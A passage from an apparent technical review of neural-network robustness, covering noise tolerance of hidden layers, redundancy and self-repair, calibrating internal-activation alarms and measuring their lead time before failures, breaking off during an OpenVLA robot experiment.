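| Fairy tales and fables | 74% | 6 of 16 | 7.38 |
| Repeated moral statements | 75% | 10 of 16 | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 75% | 7 of 16 | 6.94 |

The three models have similar accuracy, but the one trained on repeated statements differs from the other two in critical noise. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this model memorised the templates and so learned to separate the sentences by narrow margins. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

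Activation size also differed here, even within the same layer, and was about 10% lower in the model trained on repeated statements. A later analysis calculated critical noise directly from the probes' margins, without a coarse scale. The model trained on repeated statements still had the lowest value, both before normalisation (2.90, against 4.11 and 4.63) and after it (1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87). According to Reblitz-Richardson, normalisation removes about two-thirds of the gap, but this compares differences in different units. Proportionally, the value for repeated statements was 29% to 37% below the others before normalisation and 22% to 27% below them after it, so most of the gap remains.

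The statistical evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the normalised difference from the fairy-tale model runs from 0.01 to 0.91, and the results seem to rest on a single training run per text. No one checked whether the model with the lowest critical noise made more mistakes on misspelt or reworded sentences. The noise was added to stored activations that were passed only to the probe, not through the rest of the model. The experiment therefore measures how easily noise stops a probe from detecting a distinction, which may not match how easily noise misleads the model.

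### Noise that passes through the network

Other tests let the disturbed activations continue through the network to the output. Walking Noise, a forerunner of critical noise, adds noise to one layer at a time and finds the level at which the whole network's accuracy drops steeply. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a way to prepare networks for analogue chips, whose circuits are noisy. Internal noise is a real operating condition on those chips, but it is only a proxy for input disturbances such as fog or typos.

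These tests have the same problem with activation size. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, divided the layers of eight Llama and Qwen models into early, middle and late segments, added noise of a fixed size to one segment, and measured how much the generated text changed. By this measure, the early segment of Llama-2-13B was 493 times as brittle as that of Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model family, but this is doubtful because early brittleness varies 46-fold among the four Qwen models, and Qwen2.5-7B scores higher than Llama-3-70B. They did not scale the noise to the activations, so some of the gap may only reflect smaller activations in one model. They also did not test the models on perturbed inputs.

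Activation size can't explain every difference between layers, though. In the small networks tested in *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026), noise in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy more than noise in the last. The pattern was similar for multiplicative noise, which scales with each activation. The paper attributes the pattern to early noise spreading through more layers.

One remedy is to scale the noise to the representation from the start, as *NoisyCoconut* (2026) does by making the noise vector's length a chosen fraction of the hidden state's length. As this fraction grew, the accuracy of the language models tested stayed fairly stable, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. At a fraction of 0.2, accuracy was still within 2% to 5% of normal. Levene and Harris found a curve of similar shape for noisy pixels, but this doesn't show that the same inputs fail in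 both cases.

### Is internal noise a fair substitute?

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) proposes Activation Perturbation for Exploration, a method that measures how much hidden-layer noise an image classifier can tolerate on each input. It runs the same image through the network up to 1,000 times, adding fresh noise after every hidden layer. The image's escape noise is the smallest noise level at which no more than half of the runs return the original answer. A typical photograph of a horse kept its label at a noise level of 0.2, while an unusual one was soon classified as a "bird" or an "airplane".

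Escape noise is not just another measure of confidence. During training, a network's average confidence rose steadily while its average escape noise hardly changed. This makes sense because rescaling the logits changes confidence but not the answer.

Ren and colleagues checked escape noise against two properties of the training data. It was higher for images that networks can classify correctly without training on them, and lower for images that a network has to memorise. It also fell steadily as the share of training images with random labels increased. Neither check shows whether images with low escape noise are the first to fail in fog or blur.

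A network's tolerance of internal noise is not a reliable guide to how much noise it can take in its input. When the researchers added noise to the pixels instead, regular images again kept their labels longer than unusual ones, so the two kinds of noise may rank images similarly within a network. But across networks trained with different shares of random labels, tolerance of pixel noise showed no consistent trend.

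The mismatch arises because a change to the input can move a hidden layer only in directions that the earlier layers can produce, whereas internal noise moves it in all directions. Some of those directions may be harmful but unreachable from any real image. A real perturbation may also concentrate its effect in one harmful direction, where independent noise puts very little of its magnitude. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) shows how to make the noise more realistic by recording how the activations change when the inputs change, and then drawing noise with the same variances and correlations. The paper uses this noise to train networks, but it would also make a fairer stress test.

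### Tests that start from the input

*DECAF* (You, 2026) avoids the problem by changing the input itself. The method takes two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the floor colour in a picture, and gradually reveals both from the same blank starting point. At each stage it records the difference between the model's scores for the two versions. If the final difference is substantial, it counts earlier differences with the same sign as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, it counts all earlier differences as fragility.

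Suppose changing the floor colour shifts the score by 0.3 when the pictures are half visible and by 0.01 when they are complete. Floor colour then strongly affects the model's output when information is missing, even though it barely affects the final score. This measure is narrower than the distance to a boundary because it describes sensitivity to one factor along one route.

Unlike escape noise, this component has passed a test on changed inputs. Across 135 classifiers of forest-cover data, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how often a supposedly irrelevant factor changed the prediction in a different context, compared with 0.59 for the total size of the response. But the score depends heavily on how the experimenter reveals the input. On photographs with altered backgrounds, revealing the input by a different route raised fragility more than fourfold and barely changed evidence.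 The method also uses only the model's outputs, so its success is not evidence for or against monitoring hidden layers.

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, multiply each weight by the activation that enters it and mark the connection as significant if the product passes a threshold. For each class, they record how often each connection is significant, then measure the separation between the classes' patterns. In the image classifier InceptionV3, the average separation was 0.365 on ordinary photographs and 0.064 on paintings, cartoons and other renderings of the same kinds of object. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.227 to 0.078.

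Class separation thus responds to changed inputs, but Khaitan and Banerjee did not test whether it predicts which of those inputs the network gets wrong. Individual images can also lie close to a boundary even when the classes are far apart on average. Another problem is the threshold for calling a connection significant, which is the sum of all the products entering a unit, multiplied by the number of inputs to the layer. Taken literally, this makes every connection into a unit significant when the sum is negative, and hardly any when it is clearly positive. The measure may therefore mostly record which units have a negative sum.

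### Dimensionality across models

An older line of research looks for fragility in the number of dimensions that a layer's activations occupy, which in 2020 seemed a promising way to predict which networks an attacker could fool. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image classifiers with a penalty or a reward for class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond to one class much more than to others. They then counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in each layer's activations.

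Networks with less selective units had higher-dimensional early layers and were more vulnerable to worst-case attacks. These attacks also affected many more early-layer dimensions than ordinary corruptions did. One explanation is that units which respond consistently to many inputs give an attacker more to exploit. But lower selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. In ResNet-18, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%.

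These tests on corrupted and attacked inputs show that a single dimensionality figure can't measure brittleness in general. Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity rather than dimensionality, so the extra dimensions may accompany the vulnerability without causing it.

More recent work uses dimensionality to predict another kind of failure, poor transfer to new classes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured how many dimensions each class occupies in the last hidden layer, counting only variation that matters for separating the classes. They then tested how well a new linear readout of that layer could recognise classes the network had never seen. Networks with lower-dimensional classes did worse, even when their accuracy on familiar classes was nearly identical. The same pattern appeared in 20 publicly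 available model designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on familiar classes, but the older ones transferred better when they had higher dimensionality and a higher score on a related measure called utility.

Compact classes are easier to separate, which helps with the original task, but they may have lost details that a new task needs. Chou and colleagues did not test noisy or distorted inputs, so their finding may not apply to such inputs. An engineer choosing between two models would need to know whether to expect new classes, bad weather or an attacker before deciding whether higher dimensionality is an advantage.

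## Redundancy: how a layer can change and the output stay the same

Hidden representations often change a great deal without changing the answer. In the hair-colour network, for example, about a third of the cluster assignments changed under noise, while more than 85% of the answers stayed the same. The usual explanation is redundancy, which takes three forms. Several units can carry copies of the same feature, so the feature survives if some of them fail. Activations can also move in directions that the readout ignores, and later layers can compensate for damage in earlier ones. Each form lets a network absorb a disturbance, which allows time to detect internal changes before the answer fails. But each also makes it harder to tell from the size of an internal change whether the answer is likely to fail.

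### Directions that the readout ignores

Suppose the last hidden layer has three units with activations h = (2, 0, 10), and there are two classes, A and B. The logit of A minus the logit of B equals the first activation, so the network predicts A with a margin of 2. The other two activations do not affect this margin.

One perturbation adds (0, 8, 0), which gives (2, 8, 10). The cosine divergence is 0.21, but the margin is still 2 and the answer is still A. Another perturbation adds (−2.5, 0, 0), which gives (−0.5, 0, 10). The divergence is only 0.03, yet the answer flips to B. An alarm set at a divergence of 0.1 would go off for the harmless change and miss the failure.

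The large third activation is part of the reason, but it doesn't affect straight-line distance, which also ranks the two changes in the wrong order, at 8 and 2.5.

In real networks, a hidden layer can change in many ways without changing the output. The digit classifier that Levene and Harris used has 128 units in its last hidden layer and ten classes. Its answer depends only on the differences between the ten logits, and at most nine independent directions in the layer can affect those differences. Movement in the other 119 directions does not change the answer. If a perturbation moved the representation in a random direction, only about 7% of the squared distance would lie in the nine directions that matter.

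In a language model, the readout produces a logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so almost every direction has some effect. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) therefore distinguishes directions whose logits change appreciably from those where an equally large movement changes them little. The paper argues that a model can carry out high-variance computation in the directions that affect the logits little without disturbing its output. This heuristic argument explains why such an arrangement would be sensible, but doesn't prove that models have it. If they do, CKA would often measure changes that barely affect the output, since it depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

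The final readout is a poor guide to which directions an earlier layer can move in without changing the output. The layers in between can turn a movement that would have no effect on the final readout into one that changes the answer.

### One function, many hidden layers

The weights before and after a hidden layer can change together in a way that changes every activation without changing any output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves how much the weights can vary in this way in two-layer linear networks. These networks compute a hidden representation h = W₁x from the input x and then an output W₂h, with no ReLU in between. The output depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output the same.

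For example, two hidden units might have activations of 3 and 1, and the output might be the first minus the second, or 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the activations to 30 and 1, but the output is still 30/10 − 1 = 2. Input noise that used to move the first unit by 0.5 now moves it by 5, but the effect on the output is the same.

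Braun and colleagues derived an exact formula for all the weights that solve a task equally well on the training data. It allows almost any hidden representation, as long as the hidden layer keeps the information the task needs and the readout can cancel any irrelevant information mixed in with it. To illustrate this, they chose weights that made the hidden representations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant.

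They then asked whether a need to withstand noise would narrow the choice. If independent noise of variance σ² affects the inputs, the expected error is

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖² + constant.

This formula contains only the product of the weights. Two networks that compute the same function therefore tolerate input noise equally well, whatever their hidden layers look like. If the noise affects the weights instead, the part of the expected error that depends on the choice of network is proportional to

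‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X holds the training inputs. The size of the hidden activations now matters. For the single input in the example, this sum is 12 before the rescaling and about 902 after it. Braun and colleagues proved that the networks most robust to weight noise have hidden representations whose pairwise similarities follow entirely from the training data. Only rotations and reflections remain free.

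Robustness to noisy inputs, the kind that matters for brittleness, therefore does not restrict the hidden layer in this way. Two networks can give the same answers and tolerate the same noise while their activations move by very different amounts. This may help explain why typing errors moved Llama-3's activations further than Phi-3.5's even though Llama-3 was more robust, but no one has tested that explanation.

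For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues offer simulations rather than proofs. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST digits. Without changing the predicted label of any training image, they then altered the network's weights until the activations for 1,024 of those images formed a picture of two elephants.

Another simulation changed networks in three ways that exactly preserve their function: rescaling units, adding units with outgoing weights of zero, and duplicating units while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. None of these changes affected the error under input noise, but all of them made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. Duplication did less harm than the other two because the copies averaged out some of the noise. A fourth change altered the weights only for input directions that never occur in the training images. Pixel noise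 does contain those directions, so this change made the networks more sensitive to it.

As expected, the first three changes did not affect robustness to noisy inputs, since two networks with the same function give the same output for every input. But these changes show that raw displacement can be a misleading warning. Units with zero outgoing weights can move any distance, which raises the measured displacement without changing the output. The duplicates don't protect against a noisy image, because both copies receive the same noise.

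The theory describes every network that solves the task, including many that training would be unlikely to find. Braun and colleagues point out that training may favour solutions with small weights, whose representations reflect the task more closely. Networks trained in similar ways may therefore differ less than the theorems allow.

### Copies across units

Some trained networks contain groups of units that are nearly copies of one another. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, removed random units from the last hidden layer of image classifiers without retraining the rest. In a network for CIFAR-10 photographs with 512 units in that layer, random groups of about 100 units were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. The layer therefore holds about five interchangeable groups, which the researchers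 call clones.

The differences between clones look like independent noise. Once n, the number of units kept, exceeds the size of one clone, the gap between the test error and its floor shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the units therefore halves the gap, as averaging four times as many independent measurements halves the random error in the average.

Wide networks developed clones only when training penalised large weights and continued until the network made no errors on the training images. Two networks of the same size can therefore differ in how much of their last layer is redundant.

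Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, proposed a measure of how much of a layer is spare for a given task:

DR = 1 − f/N,

where N is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that reach, on average, a set share of the full layer's performance. They measured performance by training a new linear readout on the units they kept. These are the results for a share of 90%, using the second-to-last layer of networks trained on ImageNet:

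| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 can lose 90% of these units, leaving about 205, and still keep 90% of its performance. It can lose only 20% when the task is to distinguish 102 kinds of flower. The number of classes explains only part of this difference, since CIFAR-100 has almost as many classes as the flower collection.

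These results show that redundancy depends on the task as well as the layer. The same loss of units in the same network could be harmless for one task and serious for another. Nanda and colleagues found that the CKA between a random subset of units and the full layer was about the same for all the image collections, so comparing activations alone would not reveal this difference.

A ResNet50 trained on adversarial examples was more redundant than the ordinary one. This fits the idea that redundancy helps a network withstand perturbations, although adversarial training also changes much else about the network.

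The main limitation of the measure is that it uses a new readout. The new readout shows that the remaining units still contain the information, but a network in use has a fixed readout that may depend on the missing units. Doimo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the original readout.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure how much a layer depends on its individual units. Their degree of vulnerability is

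v = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) / I(X; Y).

The denominator is the information, in bits, that all the units together carry about the label Y. Each term in the numerator is the part that would be lost if unit j were removed. If three units are exact copies of the label, v is 0, because any one of them can be removed without losing information. If the label is recoverable only by combining all three, v is 3. Units can also be redundant without being copies. Some codes store information so that any two of three units reveal it but no single unit does, and v is again 0.

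Gutknecht and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with layers of only five units. Silencing one unit lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8% to 16.9%, depending on the layer. The researchers also trained networks while silencing one randomly chosen unit of a layer at every step. Silencing a unit in that layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average. Both sets of networks were almost equally accurate when intact, so their intact accuracy did not indicate how much they would lose when a unit was silenced.

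Silencing units with higher vulnerability tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The correlation is imperfect partly because a fixed readout may not use the information that remains in other units.

All these measures describe a whole layer or a single unit. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose a measure for individual inputs. They added Gaussian noise to an image's activations, then searched for a picture whose activations matched the noisy ones as closely as possible. In the lower layers of the image classifier VGG19, the search recovered the original picture almost perfectly even when the correlation between clean and noisy activations was only 0.3. They define an image's representation size as the largest displacement of its activations from which the search still recovers the original picture.

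Correctly classified images had larger representation sizes than misclassified ones, especially in the deeper layers, but the comparison used only eight images of each kind. Representation size measures whether a search can recover the picture, which doesn't guarantee that the network would still give the right answer. Like the test for critical noise, the measure also uses noise that is independent across units, the kind that redundancy cancels best.

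### Later layers that compensate

A disturbance can also disrupt one layer and fade in the next ones. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) took this vector just after the first layer and moved it gradually from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changed within a stable region, then changed sharply at the region's boundary. A typical path crossed only one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switched sign along the way. An alarm that counted switched gates would have gone off long before the boundary, without showing how close the boundary was.

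The boundaries became sharper as training progressed and as models grew. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that the flat response to small disturbances is more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the point of measurement, which suggests that the later layers help produce it. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that the residual stream tended to return to its normal path after being moved to unusual positions in the middle layers.

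A typo's effect does not always fade in this way. In Llama-3, for example, the disturbance grows. A typo is a larger change than a small artificial nudge, and it alters the tokens themselves.

By removing parts of a model, researchers have found a more specific kind of compensation, which they call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

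Self-repair has been found in models of several families and sizes. On average, it restored only part of what a removed attention head had contributed, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Possibly 30% of the recovery came from rescaling. Before the readout, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining components contribute slightly more. If the correct token has a logit of 15 after the removal and the smaller divisor raises it by 2%, rescaling restores 0.3.

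Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined a well-known case in which GPT-2-small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally help produce the name. The margin between the two names is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

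Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless unit while the model is intact, because the two can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when removed alone. An alarm that reads the activations of an intact model may therefore be unable to detect how much backup capacity is left. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues compared the effect of removing each head before and after removing the three main ones. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method limited to the intact model.

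Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components do not switch on when damage occurs. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Rather than delete these units, the researchers adjusted their signal by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the signal and −1 replaces it with the value for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

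E(λ) = own + γλ.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. They typically oppose the main signal even in normal operation, and oppose it less as that signal weakens.

For example, a main unit might add 5 to the margin while a counterweight subtracts 2, leaving 3. If a perturbation halves the main signal, the unit adds 2.5 and the counterweight subtracts 1, leaving 1.5. The margin falls by 1.5 instead of the 2.5 it would lose if the counterweight still subtracted 2. In this account, compensation softens the decline from the start and does not suddenly run out. However, the linear relationship held only between the normal signal and its full reversal, and the researchers chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation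 they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

Removing a component also shifts the residual stream, and that shift may do harm by itself. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated this effect from the loss of the component's computation. They studied an image classifier built from attention blocks and Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. They replaced a block's output with its average over a set of reference images. As a control, they made a change of the same size but shuffled it among the channels, so that it was unrelated to what the block had computed.

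In the smallest model, removing any one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by nearly the same amount. The loss depended mostly on where the change occurred. Two changes of about the same size at different blocks lowered accuracy by 0.58 and 0.08 points, so one displacement threshold for every block would make little sense.

The model lost 20.6 points when its six attention blocks were removed together, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Across three model sizes and both types of block, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Testing one block at a time therefore missed most of what the blocks contribute together.

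Redundancy also seems to depend on the input. On images with Gaussian noise, removing some of the early Mamba blocks lowered performance by up to 4.1 points more than the shuffled control did. On clean images, no block's removal exceeded its control by more than 0.19 points. Under blur and JPEG compression, the shuffled control was often more harmful than removal. Testing redundancy on clean images may therefore be misleading about how a network handles corrupted ones.

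Removing a component leaves the rest of the network with a clean input, but fog in an image or a typo in text reaches the backup components as well as the main ones. Self-repair is therefore good evidence that networks can tolerate internal damage, but weaker evidence that they can tolerate a perturbed input.

### Why the answer holds and then collapses

A majority vote shows how redundancy affects the timing of failure. Suppose that n units, with n odd, each hold a copy of a yes-or-no answer, and the readout takes the majority. A perturbation flips each copy independently with probability p. The vote fails if more than half of the copies flip:

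P(failure) = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. With five copies and p = 0.3, the chance that exactly three flip is 13.2%, the chance for four is 2.8% and the chance for all five is 0.2%, which adds up to about 16%.

| Chance that each copy flips | Failure with 1 copy | Failure with 5 copies | Failure with 101 copies |
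|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | almost never |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | almost never |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | almost never |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 45% | 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 101 copies, an alarm could detect a clear internal change at 10%, 20% and 30% while the answer stayed the same. The lead is the gap in perturbation strength between that alarm and the failure that follows. A single copy gives no lead, because the internal change and the failure are the same event.

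Redundancy also makes the failure more abrupt. As each copy's chance of flipping rises from 40% to 50%, the failure rate with 101 copies rises from 2% to 50%. With so many copies, the share that flips on any one input stays within a few points of its average, so most inputs lose their majority at about the same perturbation strength. Someone who watched only the answers would see almost no errors until shortly before the failure rate rose sharply.

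But the same internal reading corresponds to very different risks of failure in the three networks. When 30% of the copies have flipped, the risk is 30%, 16% or less than one in 50,000, depending on the network. An engineer can't tell which of these applies from the reading alone.

### When copies fail together

As with the four averaged units earlier, this protection depends on the copies flipping independently. If a perturbation always flips all the copies or none, the vote fails 30% of the time at p = 0.3, whether there is one copy or 101. The hidden layer also gives no lead, because no input flips only some of the copies.

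A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose fog flips every copy on 10% of the images and flips each copy independently with a probability of 22% on the rest. On average, 30% of the copies still flip, but the failure rate with 101 copies is now 10% instead of almost zero, and adding more copies would not lower it.

The MambaVision experiment shows a similar effect. When Kousar and Zia shuffled the changes to each of the six attention blocks separately, accuracy fell by 4.2 points. When they used the same shuffle for all the blocks in each stage, which kept the changes aligned, it fell by 7.8 points. The individual changes were the same size in both cases, but the aligned ones added up instead of partly cancelling. Alignment made no difference in the largest of the three models.

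Doimo and colleagues found that, on ordinary images, clones differ from one another by independent noise. Darkening or blurring an image could still shift all the clones in the same direction, and an attacker can search for the change that does this most effectively.

### Weighting movement by its effect on the readout

One remedy is to count only the movement that affects the answer. In the last hidden layer, an engineer can compare a representation's movement with its original margin. For the chosen class i and a rival j, the share of the margin used up is

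u = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (h − h′) / (zᵢ − zⱼ),

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the readout weights, h and h′ are the clean and perturbed representations, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the clean logits. The answer changes when u exceeds 1 for any rival. In the three-unit example, the movement of (0, 8, 0) uses up none of the margin, and the movement of (−2.5, 0, 0) uses up 1.25 times the margin. This puts the two changes in the right order.

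The measure needs a clean copy of the input. In the last layer, it equals the relative loss of logit margin, which the engineer can already compute from the outputs. The weighting can add information only in earlier layers, where the engineer would replace the readout weights with the gradient of the margin, its rate of change with respect to each activation.

*Dynamics to decision* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing two quantities. Hidden expansion is the most that any tiny input change is stretched between the input and the hidden layer. Task-visible expansion is how much of this stretching reaches the logit. The ratio of task-visible to hidden expansion is at most 1, and a low value means that the hidden layer reacts strongly to some changes that barely affect the output.

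Both approaches describe only small changes. Inside one of the stable regions found in language models, the gradient is close to zero, so even a large movement would get a low score until the representation was almost at the boundary. The weighting would remove false alarms, but it could also remove much of the advance warning. The weighting also depends on the current readout. *Dynamics to decision* points out that a large hidden expansion can reveal input directions that a small change to the readout would make visible, so an engineer who retrained the readout would have to recalculate the weights.

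Some evidence from a different task suggests that weighting by effect helps. When searching for backup heads, Gong and colleagues gave more weight to logit changes that would alter the output probabilities, which raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.941. Most of the improvement over other methods came from comparing the model before and after damage, and Gong and colleagues did not use the weighting to predict errors on perturbed inputs.

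### Calibrating the alarm for each model

The other remedy is to keep the raw measure of movement and calibrate it for each network, because each needs its own threshold. In the voting example, a 1% failure rate corresponds to 1% of copies flipped in the network with one copy, about 11% in the network with five, and about 39% in the network with 101.

An engineer can set an alarm without knowing how many redundant copies the network has. They can apply perturbations of increasing strength to a set of test inputs and record the hidden-layer reading and the share of changed answers at each strength. The alarm then goes at the highest reading at which the failure rate is still acceptable. This requires no labels if agreement between the original and perturbed predictions is a good enough measure of failure.

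The threshold applies only to the conditions of the test. The flower and CIFAR-10 results suggest that it must vary with the task, and the MambaVision results suggest that it must also vary with the layer. The type of perturbation matters most if it determines whether copies fail together. A threshold of 39%, set using independent noise, would give no advance warning of fog that flips every copy at once. The test therefore has to include the types of perturbation that the network will encounter in use.

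## What makes an internal signal early

Calibrating a threshold for one model and one kind of perturbation makes an alarm usable, but doesn't show that the alarm comes before the failure. To show that, an experimenter has to first decide how often the alarm may go off on clean inputs and what counts as a failure, then measure the gap between the alarm and the failure.

### Defining lead

De Negri and colleagues set the threshold τ with a false-alarm budget β, the largest acceptable share of healthy cases that raise an alarm:

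τ* = min {τ : at most a share β of healthy cases ever reach a score of τ}.

Engineers choose the threshold τ on one set of cases and test the alarm on another. With 1,000 clean images and a false-alarm budget of 5%, τ is a score that no more than 50 of the images reach. Without a budget, an engineer could make any alarm early by lowering its threshold until it went off all the time.

The lead is then

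lead = s_fail − s_alarm,

where s_alarm is the perturbation strength at which the score first reaches the threshold, and s_fail is the strength at which the answer first goes wrong. Suppose an experimenter adds the same noise pattern to an image at increasing strength. If the alarm goes off at σ = 0.15 and the answer flips at σ = 0.30, the lead is 0.15. A negative lead means that the alarm came too late. For a robot or a language model that works step by step, times take the place of strengths. A failure that never triggers an alarm has no lead, so an average lead means little without the share of failures detected.

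The definition of failure can affect the measured lead as much as the alarm does. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examined a monitor for machine-bearing wear that had a reported median lead of 190 minutes. The original test had set a boundary retrospectively at 20% of each bearing's lifetime, and the alarms came close to it, so the lead mostly measured how long each bearing lasted afterward. In a test based on fixed times, the monitor's median lead was 1.5 minutes, compared with 74 minutes for a classical method.

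### Lead in strength and lead in time

A strength sweep shows what happens first as someone turns up a disturbance. It translates into a warning in time only if conditions worsen gradually. If the strength grows at a steady rate r, then

lead in time = lead in strength / r.

If fog thickens by 0.05 a minute, a lead of 0.15 gives three minutes' warning. But if a car enters a fog bank and the fog strength jumps from 0 to 0.40 between two camera frames, the alarm and the wrong answer come with the same frame, so there is no advance warning. The alarm could still help someone reject that answer, but it would be detecting an error that had already occurred, and low output confidence might detect it just as well.

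A sudden disturbance can still leave time for a warning if the failure develops slowly. For example, a robot with a partly blocked camera may move sensibly for a while before it drops something. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. A measure of how much experience supported each prediction raised an alarm before all 20 of the agent's falls, in one case eight steps ahead. This measure comes from the network's output stage, so a timely warning need not come from a hidden layer.

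### Comparing alarms at the same false-alarm rate

An internal measure has an advantage over accuracy as an early signal simply because activations change gradually, whereas answers change abruptly. A fairer comparison is with another graded measure, such as output confidence or the logit margin.

In the noise example, suppose an alarm on the logit margin, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, goes off at σ = 0.12. The internal alarm still leads the failure by 0.15, but it goes off later than the margin alarm, which takes almost no extra computation. The cluster-path curves don't rule this out, because they compare path agreement only with changed answers.

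De Negri and colleagues made this kind of comparison for language models that fall into endless repetition. They used a 5% budget for every alarm and counted, among the repetitive responses that triggered it, how many did so before the repetition began:

| Alarm | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Output entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 13% | 10% | 5% |
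| Linear probe of one hidden layer | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The two output-based alarms did worse than random alarms because they react to the model's high confidence when it repeats itself, which appears only after the repetition starts. The probe's median alarm came 172 tokens before the repetition started in Apertus and 137 tokens before in Llama, but 108 tokens after in Mistral.

The comparison matches false-alarm rates, but the probes were trained on labelled examples of repetition, while the output-based alarms were fixed formulas. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from training rather than from the hidden layer. Testing a probe trained on the output probabilities would help to settle this. The probes may also partly detect response length, since repetition usually began later than healthy responses ended. The comparison covers endless repetition, which is a different problem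 from a perturbed input.

AUROC ignores timing. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, although it could never give a warning.

### The OpenVLA experiment

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (June 2026), Mahato and Ren looked for warnings of failure under perturbed inputs. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used a version trained for LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, and ran it on five of them, 20 times per task under each condition.

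The perturbations changed only the camera image. Occlusion covered part of it with a black rectangle, camera jitter moved the image sideways or up and down, and a colour shift rescaled the red, green and blue values. The robot completed 57 of 100 attempts with clean images and 17 of 100 with occlusion.

At each step, they recorded the activations inside one layer as the model produced the last part of its movement command. They tested layers 8, 10 and 16 of the 32 in the language-model part, using a separate run for each. A program then set each failure time τ at the first wrong object grasped, dropped object or stall. If it detected none of these, it used the end of the failed attempt. A step t counted as positive if it fell in a fixed window before the failure:

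0 ≤ τ − t ≤ 15.

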